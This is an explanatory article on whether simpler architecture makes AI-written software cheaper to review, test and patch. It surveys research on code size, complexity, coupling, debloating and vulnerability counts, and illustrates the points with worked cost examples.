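# Does architectural simplicity reduce the cost of overseeing AI-written software?

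## What overseeing software involves and why simplicity might make it cheaper

Overseeing software means making sure that a program does its job and does no harm. People read the code, test it, check the outside packages it relies on and fix the faults that appear after release. A growing share of code now comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. The people and companies that ship this code are still responsible for it. According to an old rule in security engineering, small, simple programs are cheaper and safer to oversee than large, tangled ones. If the rule is right, it matters more as agents write more code.

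The cost of oversight is the time and money that people spend reading, testing, vetting and correcting software, plus the harm they should expect from the faults they miss.

### Who does the work, and what it consumes

The most frequent task is reviewing a change. A developer or an agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a code base, and someone on the team reads it before merging it. When an agent wrote the change, the first reader is often the person who gave the agent the task. Review mostly uses the attention of people who know the surrounding code, because a twenty-line change can break a function in a file it never touches. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, can flag suspicious lines beforehand, but a person usually still has to sort real faults from false alarms.

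An audit covers a whole system, and specialists usually do it. In *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security*, Jain, Tsai and Porter (2017) call code review by auditors labour-intensive. They distinguish it from penetration testing, in which a team of expert attackers tries the likely ways into a system. Penetration testing can be expensive too, and they cite Google's offer of $1 million to hackers who could produce new working attacks on its Chrome browser.

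Vetting applies to code that neither the team nor its agent wrote. A dependency is a third-party package that a program uses. It is direct if the program names it and transitive if another package brings it in. A program that names one package for drawing charts may therefore run a dozen, eleven of which nobody on the team chose. Someone has to find out who maintains each package, whether it is the one the team meant to install, and whether it has known vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. A new release of a package can change any of these answers.

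Overseeing software also involves patching it months or years later. A maintainer has to find the fault, understand code that colleagues may have forgotten (or, if an agent wrote it, may never have understood), fix the fault without breaking something else, and get the fix to users. Half a century ago, McCabe (1976) had already remarked in *A Complexity Measure* that teams often spent half of their development time on testing and could spend most of their money on maintenance.

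### A simple cost model

A short formula covers all four tasks:

cost = N × e + F × (1 − d) × h

N is the amount to inspect, in lines or packages, and e is the effort each unit takes. F is the number of faults in the code, d is the share that overseers catch, and h is the average harm from a missed fault, including the cost of patching it.

Simplicity could affect every term. Less code means a smaller N, and code with fewer branches should take less thought per line, which lowers e. Code that is easier to understand should also help programmers make fewer mistakes (lower F) and reviewers catch more of them (higher d). The guide *Source Lines of Code* raises both concerns about big files, which may be unwieldy to review and hard to understand and change. Finally, h falls if the parts of a program are separate enough that a break-in to one does not give access to the rest.

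Each of these is a guess about cause and effect, and one effect can occur without the others. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has ten vulnerabilities. A reviewer reads 200 lines an hour at $100 an hour and catches six, and each one missed costs $2,000. The team then cuts the program to 5,000 lines. The figures below are invented, and they show how much the cost depends on what the team cut.

| Version | Reading | Loss from missed faults | Total | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
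|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 10,000 lines | $5,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 | 1 |
| Half the lines, half the faults | $2,500 | $4,000 | $6,500 | 1 |
| Half the lines, all ten faults remain | $2,500 | $8,000 | $10,500 | 2 |
| The same, but crammed code halves reading speed | $5,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 | 2 |

The last column is vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code (assuming that all ten eventually come to light). Density is a poor guide to total cost. In the best case the total halves and density stays the same, while in the next case the total falls by $2,500 and density doubles. Adding 10,000 harmless lines to the original would halve its density, but the team would pay another $5,000 to have someone read them. The cost calculation uses the number of faults, which a finding about faults per line does not establish.

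The formula omits the work needed to make code smaller and the value of any features lost with the deleted lines. On the second omission, Jain and colleagues point out that if fewer lines always counted as better security, the best move would be to delete all the code.

### Size and complexity, counted by hand

The standard measure of size is lines of code, the count of source lines, usually without blanks and comments. Here are ten lines of Python that decide whether a user may open a file:

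```python
def can_open(user, file):
    readers = file.readers
    if user.suspended:
        return False
    if user.is_admin or file.public:
        return True
    for group in user.groups:
        if group in readers:
            return True
    return False
```

The code refuses suspended users. It lets in administrators and anyone requesting a public file. For everyone else, the loop checks whether any of the user's groups is on the file's list of readers.

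Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. McCabe, who introduced the measure, drew a routine as a graph, with a node for each block of statements and an edge for each possible step from one block to another. He then subtracted the number of nodes from the number of edges and added two. A plain if-else has four nodes and four edges, so its complexity is 2. The result always equals the number of decisions plus one, so nobody has to draw the graph. McCabe counted each condition in a compound test separately, so the line with "or" counts twice. The function has five conditions (suspended, administrator, public, another group left to try, and group on the list), so its cyclomatic complexity is 6.

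Cyclomatic complexity is a fair guide to how many tests a function needs, but G. Ann Campbell of SonarSource, a company that makes code-analysis tools, thought it did not show how hard the function is to read. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021) compares a function that adds up prime numbers, using a loop inside a loop, with one that turns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 into words. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, yet almost anyone would find the second easier to read.

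Campbell's alternative, cognitive complexity, penalises nesting and breaks in control flow. An "if" or a loop adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting around it. A run of the same logical operator adds one point however long it is, as does a whole list of cases, and an early "return" adds nothing. On this scale the prime-number function scores 7 and the number-to-word function scores 1. The University of Stuttgart's summary of *Validation of the Cognitive Complexity Metric for Code Comprehension* reports that code with higher scores tends to take longer to understand, which is outside support for the metric.

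The file-opening function scores 6 on this scale too. But a programmer could shorten it to nine lines by replacing the third and fourth lines with the test "if not user.suspended:" and indenting the next five lines beneath it. The shorter version gives the same answers.

| Part of the function | Cyclomatic, both versions | Cognitive, ten lines | Cognitive, nine lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 1 | 0 | 0 |
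| Suspended? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Administrator or public file? | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Loop over groups | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group on the list? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 9 |

### Short code, simple code and simple architecture

The nine-line version is shorter but, by Campbell's score, harder to follow. In larger pieces of code, too, shorter does not always mean simpler. In the 1970s some firms limited the length of program modules, IBM to 50 lines, and McCabe pointed out that a 50-line program could consist of 25 "if" statements in a row. Each one doubles the number of possible routes through the program, which makes about 33.5 million, and nobody would test more than a small fraction of them. The program would meet IBM's limit, but its cyclomatic complexity of 26 would exceed the limit of 10 that McCabe proposed instead. He called his limit "reasonable, but not magical" and waived it for long lists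 of cases. Low cyclomatic complexity does not mean there is little to read, either, since a thousand statements that run straight from top to bottom have a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

Architecture is how the parts of a program fit together, so a count taken inside one function cannot capture it. The usual measure is coupling, the degree to which parts depend on one another. *Intermodule Coupling*, a set of teaching notes from UNC Chapel Hill, explains that low coupling is appealing because it limits the "ripple effect", in which a change to one module causes errors in others. When coupling is high, an overseer cannot check a change by reading only the changed lines.

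Splitting code up does not by itself make it simpler. McCabe showed that the complexity of several routines is the sum of their separate scores. Cut a routine with 20 decisions into two routines with ten each, and the total goes from 21 to 22, since every routine starts at 1. *Source Lines of Code* recommends spreading a large file across several smaller ones, which likewise leaves the reader with as many lines as before. Any gain comes from being able to read one piece and ignore the rest. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) thought of simplicity this way in *Structured Design*, where they wanted to divide a system into pieces that people could consider, fix and change separately. Splitting the routine achieves very little if both halves keep altering the same data, because the reader then needs both open at once.

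Programs of similar size can differ a good deal in this respect. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) mapped the dependencies inside the first version of the Mozilla web browser and a version of the Linux operating system of comparable size, and found significant differences in structure.

Third-party packages complicate all three ideas. A program can be 300 lines long, easy to read and neatly arranged, and still run hundreds of thousands of lines of code from its dependencies. Whether such a program is small depends on whether its dependencies are counted.

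### Where the idea comes from

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write their own programs and might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user was allowed to do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests had to be complete.

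Anderson argued that the mechanism must be small so that people can prove it works in every case. Without that proof, he reasoned, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure. Hiring people to break in is no substitute, because a failed attack doesn't show whether the system is secure. GCOS III, an operating system then in use on Honeywell machines, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions and failed the report's size test on "sheer size".

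However, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) attributes the difficulty to design as much as to size. Nearly all of the code in such systems ran with unlimited privileges, so all of it had to be correct. If only a small kernel has those privileges, only the kernel needs certifying. In the terms of the cost model, the panel's proposal reduces N by changing the architecture, without requiring a smaller operating system.

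Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle its lasting name, "economy of mechanism", in 1975. It was their first rule for designing protection mechanisms, stated as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." They argued that normal use of security code does not reveal mistakes that allow improper access, because normal users do not attempt such access. Someone therefore has to inspect the software line by line, and "for such techniques to be successful, a small and simple design is essential."

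Both texts concern a small core that someone intends to check completely. Later researchers applied the idea to whole programs. Jain and colleagues surveyed papers from several leading computer systems and security conferences and found 384 that used lines of code as evidence of security or insecurity, compared with 31 that formally verified or mathematically proved the security of their systems. Applying the principle to AI-written software extends it further, to ordinary business code that reviewers read once, in part, under time pressure. The 1970s argument does not automatically apply to such code, because it concerned what makes a complete check possible, and most software is never checked completely.

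For simplicity to lower the cost of overseeing such software, several things would have to be true:

- Do larger programs have more vulnerabilities, and does the number rise as fast as the line count?
- Do complexity and coupling add to the danger once size is taken out of the comparison?
- When a team drops a package and writes the function itself, does it remove more risk than it adds?
- Do reviewers read small, simple changes faster, and do they catch more of the faults?
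- Do AI tools write more code, or add more packages, than the task needs, and does review take longer as a result?
- Can automated review, tests and proofs do enough of the checking that size stops mattering?
- Do rules that force code to be smaller reduce faults and effort, or do small programs have fewer problems for some other reason?

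## Code size and the number of vulnerabilities

In most studies, larger programs have more known vulnerabilities than smaller ones, but fewer per thousand lines. The cost model uses only the total number of vulnerabilities.

### Count and density

A short equation keeps the two apart. Suppose the number of vulnerabilities V depends on size S, in thousands of lines, like this:

V = a × S^b

The constant a scales the overall count, and the exponent b sets how fast the count grows with size. Dividing both sides by S gives the density, a × S^(b−1). If b is 1, every extra thousand lines adds the same number of vulnerabilities, so density stays constant. If b is between 0 and 1, the count still rises with size, but density falls.

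If b = 0.8, doubling the code multiplies the number of vulnerabilities by 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is a 74% increase. It multiplies their density by 2^−0.2, or 0.87, which is a 13% decrease. Halving the code removes 43% of the vulnerabilities but raises their density by 15%. A manager who watched only density would therefore think that doubling the code made the program safer and that halving it made the program less safe.

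| Exponent b | Count if code doubles | Density if code doubles | Count if code halves | Density if code halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | +31% | −34% | −24% | +53% |
| 0.8 | +74% | −13% | −43% | +15% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | −50% | no change |
| 1.2 | +130% | +15% | −56% | −13% |

The equation compares programs of different sizes. If a team halves its own program, the number of vulnerabilities may or may not fall by the amount the equation predicts, depending on which half the team deletes.

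### Estimates from real programs

Jain and colleagues estimated the 0.39 in the table from 164 open-source applications, most of them written in C. They plotted lines of code against entries in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the main public list of known vulnerabilities). Their fitted line predicts about nine vulnerabilities for a program of 100,000 lines and about twelve for one of 200,000. Even on a logarithmic scale, size accounted for only a quarter of the variation. They concluded that line counts are of very little use for comparing two programs whose sizes are within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, a range that covers most of the choices a development team makes.

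Another approach is to follow the same programs as they grow. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden ran one static analysis tool on fourteen popular web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia, using a version from each week between mid-2006 and mid-2010.

| | 2006 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 684,654 | 1,182,917 | +73% |
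| Suspected vulnerabilities | 19,253 | 23,613 | +23% |
| Per thousand lines | 28.12 | 19.96 | −29% |

The applications ended the period with 4,360 more suspected vulnerabilities than they started with, even though the density fell. Doyle and Walden saw this fall in density as an improvement, and in a sense it was. Density fell in eight of the fourteen projects, but the total number of suspected vulnerabilities fell in only four of those eight.

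Doyle and Walden thought this meant that developers were writing cleaner code by 2010. Findings did rise by fewer than nine for each thousand lines of net growth, which totaled about 498,000 lines, but that net figure includes repairs to old code. One WordPress release in early 2007 removed about a thousand findings. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives more direct evidence because it tracks when each suspected vulnerability first appeared. GitHub ran its own static analysis tool on every commit to several thousand popular projects over five years and found that a line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. So new code seems to introduce faults roughly in proportion to its length (b close to 1), and density can still fall in a growing program if people keep fixing the old parts.

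Differences between projects affect density much more than size does. In June 2006, the fourteen PHP applications ranged from 2.1 to 202 findings per thousand lines. With b = 0.8, a tenfold difference in size would change density by only 37%.

The measuring method matters about as much. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) gives 0.07 vulnerabilities per thousand lines for the web server Tomcat, hundreds of times less than the PHP average, but that figure counts published vulnerabilities, and a static analysis tool flags far more than people ever report. The same paper observes that smaller systems seem to have higher densities and questions whether density is a suitable measure when it depends so heavily on a system's size or type.

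The largest recent study compares individual source files. In *Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics*, Diouf, Toe and colleagues (2026) used the Open Source Vulnerabilities database to find 7,685 security bugs with a known fix, dating from 2005 to 2022. After filtering out trivial edits, they labelled every source file that a fix changed as buggy and compared these files with the others in the same projects. Of the 338,442 file records, 33,294 were buggy. The median buggy file had 54 executable statements, compared with 16 for the median clean file.

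This is good evidence that vulnerabilities turn up in bigger files, and it held in all seven of the package and advisory collections they drew on. It doesn't settle anything about density. A file with three times as many statements has three times as many places for a mistake, even if each statement is equally risky. The labels may also exaggerate the gap, since there are more than four buggy records for each bug and a large central file is likely to get touched by a fix whose real cause is elsewhere. Diouf and colleagues themselves deny that size causes security bugs, and they warn developers against splitting code just to improve the numbers. (They also trained models to predict buggy files, which belongs with the evidence on complexity.)

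### Popular code has more known vulnerabilities

All of these counts cover only known vulnerabilities, which equal the true number multiplied by the share that people have found. That share may differ between small and large programs. If it varies with size as S^c, researchers will measure an exponent of b + c instead of the true exponent b. If large programs are searched harder because they are better known, c is positive, and with c = 0.2 a measured exponent of 1 would mean a true exponent of 0.8. If large programs are instead harder to search thoroughly, c is negative, and a measured exponent of 0.8 could come from code in which every line is equally risky (b = 1, c = -0.2).

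Cryptographic libraries show how large the distortion might be. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, counted 153 CVE entries from 2010 to 2020 for OpenSSL, the most widely used of these libraries. LibreSSL and BoringSSL, which other teams developed from copies of OpenSSL's code, had six and one. These counts don't reliably measure how much safer the two newer libraries are. The copies date only from 2014, and a flaw in code they share with OpenSSL may well be recorded under OpenSSL's name. The Heartbleed flaw, to which up to 66% of websites were vulnerable, was also discovered in OpenSSL that year, which gave researchers a strong reason to keep looking for flaws there. Blessing and colleagues normally studied only libraries with at least ten entries, but they made an exception for these two as a case study.

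The sample behind the 0.39 exponent has a related problem. Jain and colleagues included only programs whose first and latest CVE entries were at least five years apart, so every program has at least two entries, and small programs with no recorded vulnerabilities are missing. The small programs in the sample probably have more recorded vulnerabilities than small programs in general, which would lower the exponent.

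A program's age also distorts its vulnerability count. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study of the OpenBSD operating system by Ozment and Schechter, which found that the median vulnerability lasted at least 2.6 years before discovery. A new program will therefore have few known vulnerabilities at first, whatever its quality. Rescorla modelled discoveries in the web servers Apache and IIS as arriving at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that the vulnerabilities were running out. If that is typical, a vulnerability count partly measures how many years people have spent searching.

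Static analysis avoids some of the problems with CVE counts, because the tool applies the same checks to every program. But when Doyle and Walden checked a sample of their findings by hand, 18% were false alarms, and the previous version of their tool could recognise only 13 types of PHP vulnerability, compared with 73 for the newer one. I would still trust it more than CVE counts for comparing a big program with a small one.

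### What happens when someone deletes code

In debloating studies, researchers remove the code that a given group of users doesn't need and check which known vulnerabilities are removed with it. This is closer to an experiment than comparing large programs with small ones, which can't show the effect of deleting code.

Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019), in *Less is More*, removed unused code from four PHP web applications. They first traced 69 known vulnerabilities to the lines responsible. Then they exercised each application with scripts that followed online tutorials, a program that clicked and typed at random for 12 hours per type of user, a web crawler and a vulnerability scanner, and recorded which code ran. In one version of the experiment they deleted every file that had never run, and in the other they also deleted unused functions in the remaining files.

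| Application | Known vulnerabilities | Gone after deleting files | Gone after deleting functions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 69 | 13 (19%) | 27 (39%) |
| Average share of code deleted | | 33.1% | 46.8% |

In both versions, the share of known vulnerabilities removed was smaller than the share of code removed. The remaining code therefore had fewer known vulnerabilities than the original, but at a slightly higher density.

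Deleting unused code doesn't fix faults in the code that is used. Most of WordPress's 20 vulnerabilities were in the code for logging in, posting and commenting, which practically every user needs. All three cryptographic vulnerabilities in the sample also remained. One was a flaw in how phpMyAdmin encrypts cookies, and that code always runs because every page handles cookies.

Some of the deleted code was also harmless. Test files, which an attacker can't normally reach, made up as much as 15% of one version of Magento. Attackers also couldn't reach six of the 69 vulnerabilities under the applications' default settings. The more thorough deletion removed 21 of the other 63, or a third. Switching a feature off doesn't always stop attackers, however. Amin Azad and colleagues mention a WordPress plugin that attackers could exploit even after the site's owner had disabled it. Deleting the plugin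 would have prevented this.

Of eight attacks that worked on the original applications, four failed on the slimmed-down ones. This result depends on the researchers' guess about what users do, because a real user might need a function that no tutorial or random click reached.

Jahanshahi, Amin Azad and colleagues later built a tool that removed about the same share of vulnerabilities as the 2019 experiment with a much smaller cut. *Minimalist* used static analysis to decide what to delete from four popular PHP applications. It removed 18% of the code on average and 38% of 45 known vulnerabilities. With b = 0.8, an 18% cut should remove only about 15% of vulnerabilities. The same formula predicts 40% for the deeper cut in the 2019 experiment, which is almost exactly what happened, but given the *Minimalist* result and WordPress's 10%, that match looks like luck. No single exponent describes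 how deleting code affects the number of vulnerabilities. A team removes more of them by deleting one exposed feature that nobody uses than by trimming the same number of lines across the whole program.

### Moving code instead of deleting it

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full control of the machine. Linux puts most of its services there, including file systems and device drivers, and by 2018 its kernel had about 26 million lines of code. A microkernel keeps only the essentials and runs everything else as separate programs with limited privileges, much as Anderson's panel had recommended in 1972. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,000 lines.

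In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) assessed how this design would have affected the 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities on record in late 2017. They imagined a system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, running one security-critical application that needs the network, storage and a display. Two of them judged each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three vulnerabilities for lack of information, leaving 112.

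| Effect on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, thanks to the microkernel design | 33 | 29% |
| No harm if the microkernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only shut down a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

A faulty driver for wireless peripherals belongs in the first row. In Linux it could give an attacker control of the whole machine, but in the imagined system the attacker would get only the few privileges the driver needs. The design therefore lowers h, the harm from a missed fault, but doesn't change the number of lines or faults in the driver. Small size matters for the second row because it made a proof of seL4 feasible.

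This estimate is generous. Nobody built the system, so the count leaves out the new faults it would have introduced. Biggs and colleagues also assumed a bug-free application designed to rely on the other services as little as possible. One of them, Heiser, helped create seL4. But even if the true share of harmless cases is well below 40%, the gain would not require removing any functions.

### Age and programming language

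The risk in a line of code also depends on its age. Google (2024) describes vulnerabilities as having a half-life, meaning that as people find and fix them, the number left in a given piece of code falls by a steady proportion each year. If the average vulnerability lasts 2.5 years, about 14% (e^−2) remain after five years, so five-year-old code would have 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google gets 3.4 times fewer when it uses the longer lifetimes from a study of open-source projects.

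Google applied this in Android. From around 2019, its developers wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most of the mistakes that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. They left most of the old C and C++ code in place. Memory-safety faults fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their number fell too. Google achieved this without having to shrink Android, and while most of the code was still in unsafe languages.

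Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that Android's developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. At the C and C++ density, a program would have to be cut to about 1,000 lines to have only one expected vulnerability.

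The Rust rate is based on a single near-miss, and people have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer. Even if the true number were five or six times higher, the gap would still be close to a thousandfold. A bigger limitation is that these figures cover only memory safety. Rust won't stop a programmer from forgetting to check whether a user may open a file. Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size, so shorter code doesn't explain the difference.

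Rewriting old code to make it smaller can increase the number of vulnerabilities, because new code tends to have more of them per line. Suppose a team replaces 1,000 lines of five-year-old code with 500 new lines in the same language, and the new lines are as risky as new code usually is. By Google's figures, the team would have half as much code to read but between 1.7 and 3.7 times as many vulnerabilities. Deleting old lines that nobody needs avoids this problem.

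## Complexity and coupling after size is taken into account

Large files tend to have more branches, more links to other files, and more vulnerabilities than small ones, so a correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities may only reflect file size. If complexity and coupling add risk of their own, a team could make its software safer by simplifying the structure without deleting any lines. Much of the evidence comes from vulnerability prediction models, which researchers build to help security teams decide which files to inspect first.

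### How a vulnerability prediction model works

To build a model, a researcher takes a release of a program and records several metrics for each file, such as its cyclomatic complexity or the number of times people have changed it. Files that developers later had to repair because of a vulnerability count as vulnerable, and all the others count as clean. A statistical method then works out how much weight to give each metric. A common choice is logistic regression:

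p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …))

Each x is a metric, each β is its weight (β0 is a constant), and p is the estimated probability that the file is vulnerable. The researcher applies the weights to files that were not used to set them, ideally from a later release. The researcher can then flag every file whose p is above a threshold, often 0.5, or rank the files by p.

Suppose a program has these six files:

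| File | Lines | Complexity | Changes last year | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 300 | 4 | No |
| B | 1,500 | 220 | 30 | Yes |
| C | 700 | 90 | 25 | Yes |
| D | 400 | 50 | 12 | No |
| E | 300 | 40 | 3 | No |
| F | 100 | 10 | 2 | No |

One model ranks the files by complexity and another by recent changes. A reviewer reads the top three files in each ranking, which are A, B and C for complexity and B, C and D for recent changes.

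| Score | Meaning | Complexity model | Change model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of vulnerable files flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of flagged files that are vulnerable | 67% | 67% |
| False alarm rate | Share of clean files flagged | 25% | 25% |
| Reading | Share of all lines in flagged files | 84% | 52% |

The models tie on the first three scores, but a reviewer has to read 4,200 lines with the complexity model and 2,600 with the change model. A reviewer who picked lines at random would have to read the whole 5,000-line program to expect to find everything, so the complexity model reduces the reading by 16% and the change model by 48%.

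### Firefox, the Red Hat kernel and Windows Vista

Shin and Williams (2008) tested the claim, often made by security experts, that complexity is the enemy of security. They compared nine complexity measures with the record of security problems in the Mozilla browser's JavaScript engine and found correlations of at most 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a companion paper, Shin and Williams (2008) used complexity to predict which functions were vulnerable. The models raised few false alarms but missed more than 79% of the vulnerable functions. They were still over 90% accurate because few functions were vulnerable, and a model that flags almost nothing gets the rest right.

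Three years later, Shin, Meneely and colleagues ran a larger test in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), comparing 28 metrics of three kinds. The complexity metrics describe the code itself and include line counts and coupling. Code churn metrics measure how often and how much people have changed a file. Developer activity metrics cover how many people worked on the file and what else they worked on.

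Shin and colleagues collected 34 releases of Firefox, each with more than 10,000 files and two million lines, and traced 468 bug reports about vulnerabilities to the files that developers had changed in response. They merged the releases into groups of three and used earlier groups to predict which files in later groups were vulnerable. They also studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, which had 13,568 files, over three million lines and 258 known vulnerabilities. They had only one release of it, so they repeatedly trained on nine tenths of the files and tested on the rest. They aimed for a recall of at least 70% with a false alarm rate below 25%.

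| Result | Complexity models | Churn, developer and combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: recall | 76–86% | 68–88% |
| Firefox: false alarm rate | 22–34% | 17–26% |
| Firefox: share of lines to read | 74–85% | 49–65% |
| Firefox: reading saved | −3% to 7% | 16–42% |
| Red Hat: runs that met the target | 0 of 100 | More than half |
| Red Hat: reading saved | 7% | Over 28% |

On Firefox, the complexity models caught about as many vulnerable files as the other models, but they did it by flagging the biggest files. The last measure in the table is a rough control for size. If a model saves a share s of the reading, the flagged code has 1/(1 − s) times as many vulnerabilities per line as the whole program. That ratio is 0.97 to 1.08 for the Firefox complexity models, so complex files had more vulnerabilities than simple ones but hardly any more per line. The ratio is 1.2 to 1.7 for the churn,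 developer and combined models.

Some single metrics did as well as whole models. In Firefox, the number of changes to a file met the target in all 80 predictions. In the Red Hat kernel, only the number of developers who had worked on a file met it in more than half of the runs. Some of the advantage of these history metrics may come from the fact that a file many people work on has more people who might notice a flaw.

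Precision was below 5% for every model, so more than 95% of the files each one flagged were clean. Precision was this low because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable. Among 10,000 files, a model that just met the target would flag 98 of the 140 vulnerable ones and 2,465 clean ones. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 files. Shin and colleagues calculated that a security engineer who spent a day on each would need over seven years.

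Windows Vista produced the opposite pattern. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010), studied its binaries, or compiled files. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code and 66 published vulnerabilities. They trained their models on a random two thirds of the binaries, tested them on the remaining third, and repeated this 100 times. Churn, organisational measures and counts of dependencies between binaries each reached a median precision of 67%, but the best median recall, with all the metrics combined, was only about 20%. Part of the contrast with Firefox is probably due to how Shin and colleagues trained their models. They discarded clean files until they had equal numbers of clean and vulnerable ones, which makes a model much more likely to flag a file.

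The Vista models were more useful for ranking. The binary at the top of the complexity model's list was vulnerable 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the organisational model, which used facts such as how many of a binary's engineers had since left Microsoft. Among individual metrics, the number of edits had the highest correlation with vulnerabilities, at 0.29, followed by total lines of code and total cyclomatic complexity, both at 0.28. Because their correlations are nearly identical, lines of code and cyclomatic complexity may well be measuring the same thing.

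### What happens when size is held constant

Statisticians call size a confounder in this case because it affects both of the things being compared and so creates a link between them. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) uses an invented example to show how strong this misleading link can be. The example concerns classes, the bundles of data and functions that make up many programs.

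| Classes | Faulty, high coupling | Faulty, low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Among classes of similar size, coupling makes no difference to the odds of a fault. The top row, which does not account for size, shows odds 22.9 times as high in highly coupled classes. Most of those classes are large, and large classes are more likely to have faults.

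El Emam and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a real C++ telecommunications framework, where users' failure reports had been traced to 192 faults in 70 of 174 classes. For each metric, they ran one logistic regression with the metric alone and another that added lines of code. The figures below show the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, so a value of 1 means no effect.

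| Metric | Correlation with size | Metric alone | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (functions) in the class | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods the class can reach | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to an inherited class | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

With size in the model, none of the four metrics had a statistically significant effect, while size still raised the odds by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. The first three metrics rise so closely with size that a sample of 174 classes can do little to separate their effects from that of size. Coupling is only loosely related to size, so its test was fairer, and its effect shrank almost to nothing. El Emam and colleagues did not consider this result conclusive. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design metrics, including the number of states a class could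 be in, still predicted defects after they controlled for size. Both datasets cover faults in general, of which vulnerabilities are a small part.

Gil and Lalouche argued in 2017 that dividing complexity by the number of lines doesn't remove the influence of size, and they concluded that size was the only valid code metric. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that dividing by lines fails and explained why for cyclomatic complexity. The formula adds 1 to the number of decisions, and that 1 adds more complexity per line in a short function than in a long one. A three-line function that adds two numbers has a complexity of 1, or 33 per hundred lines, while a 60-line function with nine decisions has a complexity of 10, or 17 per hundred lines. Dividing by size therefore makes short functions look complex, just as vulnerability density can make small programs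 look bad.

A study of AI-written code gives another reason to doubt that low complexity means low risk. For *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took human-written Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had AI models write versions from the functions' short descriptions, which produced 787,562 pairs. The AI versions had about half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, but in Python and Java, static analysis found more security problems in them, and more severe ones. In C, the AI versions had fewer severe memory-safety problems than the human versions. Once Improta and colleagues controlled for size, complexity metrics did little to predict where problems would appear.

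Some of these AI functions may be short because they lack checks that the human versions had picked up over years of use. The comparison measures risk by what static analysis tools flagged. It also covers older models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, so it may not hold for current ones. A reviewer still shouldn't skip a function because its complexity score is low.

### Objections to controlling for size

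Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that size cannot be a confounder, because a confounder has to come earlier in the chain of causes than the metric it distorts. Developers can often measure a design's coupling before they write the code. If a payment module must exchange data with six other modules, for example, programmers have to write code for all six connections, and the extra code makes the module larger and brings more faults. Coupling here causes faults by increasing size, so holding size constant would hide harm that coupling does.

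If Evanco is right, simplifying a design can prevent faults by shortening the code, even when coupling has no effect after a control for size. Comparing code of equal size still makes sense for the narrower question of whether structure matters when the number of lines stays the same.

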